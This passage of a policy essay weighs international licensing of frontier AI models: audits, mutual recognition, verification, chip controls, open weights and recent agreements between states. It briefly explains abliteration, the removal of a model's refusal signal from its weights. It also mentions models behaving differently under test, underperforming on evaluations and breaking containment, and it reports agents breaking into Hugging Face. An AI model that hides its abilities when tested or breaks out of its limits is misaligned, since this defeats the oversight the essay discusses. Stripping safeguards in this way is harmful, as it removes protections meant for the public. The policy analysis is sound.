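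| Mutual recognition (Venice) | Make A's refusal count in B, if the agreement covers refusals | Comparable tests, and a law that gives effect to a foreign decision |
| Verification (Venice) | Let A check B's claims about the model's safeguards | Permission for audits, software records or monitoring built into chips |

The audit puts pressure on B only if B's companies earn a lot abroad. If failing the audit would cost them $10 billion a year in foreign sales, but B expects unrestricted releases to be worth $15 billion at home, B will prefer to fail. The countries that matter most are the hardest to pressure. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

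If B failed the audit, its careful developers would also suffer. That would be unfair, but it would give them a reason to lobby B's government for better rules. Even if B passed, its regulator could interpret the evidence differently and approve this particular model.

B also has to believe that the auditors are neutral. Dong (2026) argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also served as tools of industrial policy, protecting some companies and controlling access to markets. The complaint has some basis, since the US order against Anthropic in June shut out users by nationality and without a published standard. But any country whose developers expect to fail the tests also has an incentive to make this complaint.

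Mutual recognition could make A's position worse. Countries usually recognise each other's approvals, which spares developers repeat tests but lets the most lenient authority decide for everyone. If five authorities each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass it. The Venice signatories also wanted national frameworks to be comparable, which would reduce the differences developers could exploit.

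States could agree to recognise refusals too, so that one refusal would hold a model back everywhere until experts from several countries had reviewed the evidence. But B would then temporarily give up the final say over its own companies, and few governments would do that for a rival.

Verification would help if B replied that the developer runs the model only with a classifier that blocks attacks. Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the weights. A could use these to confirm that the classifier was on, but not that it works well. Copies that B never declared would produce no records. The Venice signatories expected states to check developers' results first and other states' claims only "in the future".

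Dong points out that rivals verified arms-control agreements during the Cold War without trusting each other. The Venice signatories argue that trusted verification methods have let states commit to agreements despite geopolitical tensions. These precedents are a good reason to start the research now. But Dong accepts that AI is harder to verify, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test.

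A could instead restrict B's supply of chips without B's consent. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Chip limits slow careful and careless developers alike. If A keeps the limits in place whatever B's safety rules are, they give B no reason to improve those rules.

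### When the developer publishes the weights

If B's developer publishes the model's weights, most of these mechanisms stop working. The developer is giving the model away, so losing A's market costs it little, and B can no longer order the developer to switch the model off. Anyone who runs a copy can also remove the classifier and the record-keeping software.

A licensing authority therefore has to decide before the weights are published, and it has to judge the model as an attacker would run it. People can train away a model's refusals or use abliteration, which finds the internal signal associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. The developer has to show in its safety case that the model can't do serious harm even after such changes.

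The authority can attach conditions to the developer's licence, but those conditions don't automatically bind people who download copies of the model. That is a good reason to make people register "open-source copies and derivatives" of models above a set level of capability, as the IDAIS signatories demanded at Ditchley. With a register, an authority could warn a hospital that its adapted model had a newly discovered flaw, but a criminal gang wouldn't register its copy. A legislature could also put the duty on websites that host models and cloud companies that run them, which are far fewer than the users and easier to inspect. That would still miss copies that people pass to each other directly.

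#### How much time a refusal buys

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If an authority refuses a closed model, people will probably be able to download something comparable about four months later, unless governments stop the open models too. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can manage doubles roughly every four to seven months. At those rates, a model four months behind can manage tasks half to two-thirds as long as the leading model can.

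The true delay could be shorter or longer. An average gap may not apply to a particular skill such as hacking. Open developers may also catch up partly by distillation, training a model on another model's answers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese developers do this with American models, and called it stealing, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. If distillation explains much of their progress, refusing to license a closed model would also slow open ones, because their developers could not copy its answers. If open developers mostly make progress independently, the refusal would delay public access to the same capabilities by about four months at best. The size of the gap alone is not enough to tell which is true.

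The four months before a comparable open model arrives are useful if defenders use them to prepare. The developer could give the refused model to a few trusted security teams, who would find and fix flaws in common software before attackers had an equivalent tool. But if hospitals take six months to install the fixes, they will still be exposed when the open model arrives.

Holding a capability back for longer would require similar rules in every country with a developer able to build it. If six developers in countries that don't require a licence could each build a model with that capability, and each has an independent 30% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 88%.

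#### The case for open release

Nobody can recall open weights once they are released, which makes them both valuable and dangerous. The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 would not have affected a Norwegian hospital running an open model on its own computers, and its patients' records would never have left the building. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model's internal workings without asking the developer, which is much of the access that Bengio and colleagues want for auditors.

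Bessent has argued for more open models so that large laboratories can't capture their regulators, but he is much less keen on foreign ones. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Bessent warned in November of a rapid increase in foreign models, mostly Chinese, and claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. That is wrong, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A licensing authority should give American and Chinese open models the same test, or Dong's complaint about industrial policy will be correct.

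A licence could spare most open models without abandoning the test for dangerous ones:

- The developer of a model below the early-warning thresholds could publish it after the limited testing that the Venice signatories proposed.
- Someone who adapts a published model could skip the test unless the changes might add a dangerous skill. Teaching a model Norwegian would be exempt, but training it on thousands of working exploits would not.
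- A model that adds little to existing tools could also be exempt, if the authority compares it with the tools available on a fixed date. Otherwise ten releases, each 10% better than the last, would permit a model 2.6 times as capable.
- The developer of a model near the threshold could offer it on its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. The authority would see how people misuse the model while the developer could still switch it off.

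The last option would delay publication by more than the current gap between open and closed models, so developers would resist it, and the authority should use it sparingly.

### What states have agreed

None of the international agreements that governments announced between September and November 2026 commits a state to test frontier models before release.

#### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Declaration comes closest to the scientists' proposals. French President Emmanuel Macron brought together governments and AI companies on 9 November, and they promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine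 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

The lists of signatories differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil-society groups. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain some of the differences. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Bessent attended the meeting.

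The signatories commit to comply with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities" throughout a model's life, under the authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. A state could use this promise to justify requiring a licence. But the promise doesn't require any state to set standards, and a developer in a country without them has none to comply with.

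Developers made a weaker promise about testing. They will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already chooses its own evaluators could continue to do so.

The shutdown promise is better because developers commit to mechanisms that can stop models "within their control", including during training and internal use, which the approval clause in the Venice statement didn't clearly cover. The promise doesn't cover published weights, because developers no longer control them. The developers acknowledge the danger of abliteration in open models and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open development, but they don't commit to any particular measure.

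Evaluators' non-sensitive findings will go into a public repository in a standard format. The repository could become the basis for mutual recognition, because authorities can't accept each other's results until they can compare them. However, the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister also stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which would bring the subject to a group that includes the United States and China.

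Macron used much stronger language about a separate declaration on children, which dozens of countries signed that month. According to UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children*, he said they had agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorisation. This is Macron's summary, and the signatories aim for concrete results by 2045. Taken literally, it would require a licence for almost all public chatbots, since teenagers use them.

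#### China's position on testing

Chinese officials have supported testing in general terms for years. In 2023, China's ambassador to the UN called for stronger evaluation over "the entire life cycle of AI" and for people to be able to press a stop button. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for a global framework based on consensus, with laws, monitoring and early warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, collected these statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the selection favours that conclusion.

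TC260, the standards committee behind China's chatbot tests, provides more specific evidence. In September 2026 it published a framework that lists deception and disobedience among the risks of AI models and covers reports of models underperforming on evaluations and breaking containment. Its 2024 list of 31 risks was mostly about content. However, naming these risks in a framework doesn't oblige developers to test for them, and China's existing checks before launch are domestic rules that involve no promise to other states.

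China is also building international institutions. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation tools, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chinese officials describe the organisation mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation. It could host the audits that the Beijing signatories wanted, but the United States is unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai judge its rules.

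Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University, goes further than the officials and wants rigorous evaluation of each model's most troubling capabilities before release, with tests that third parties can repeat. That is close to what the IDAIS signatories want, but an academic's opinion doesn't bind the Chinese government.

#### The US–China dialogue

The US and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to their accounts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

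The incident channel would operate after something has gone wrong. It also depends on domestic law, because a government can't pass on an incident that its companies haven't reported. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to share.

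Bessent came closest to the subject of licensing on 10 November, when he said the United States expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful, but he was describing what he expected the two sides to discuss, not a duty to test.

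Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

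Trump said after the summit that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which seems to rule out an international audit with power over market access.

As a more modest step, the two governments might still exchange a few of their tests for hacking ability, and each could run the other's tests on its own developers' models. Neither would have to reveal any weights or accept the other's judgement, and each would learn what the other considers dangerous. Both would need to keep the tests away from developers.
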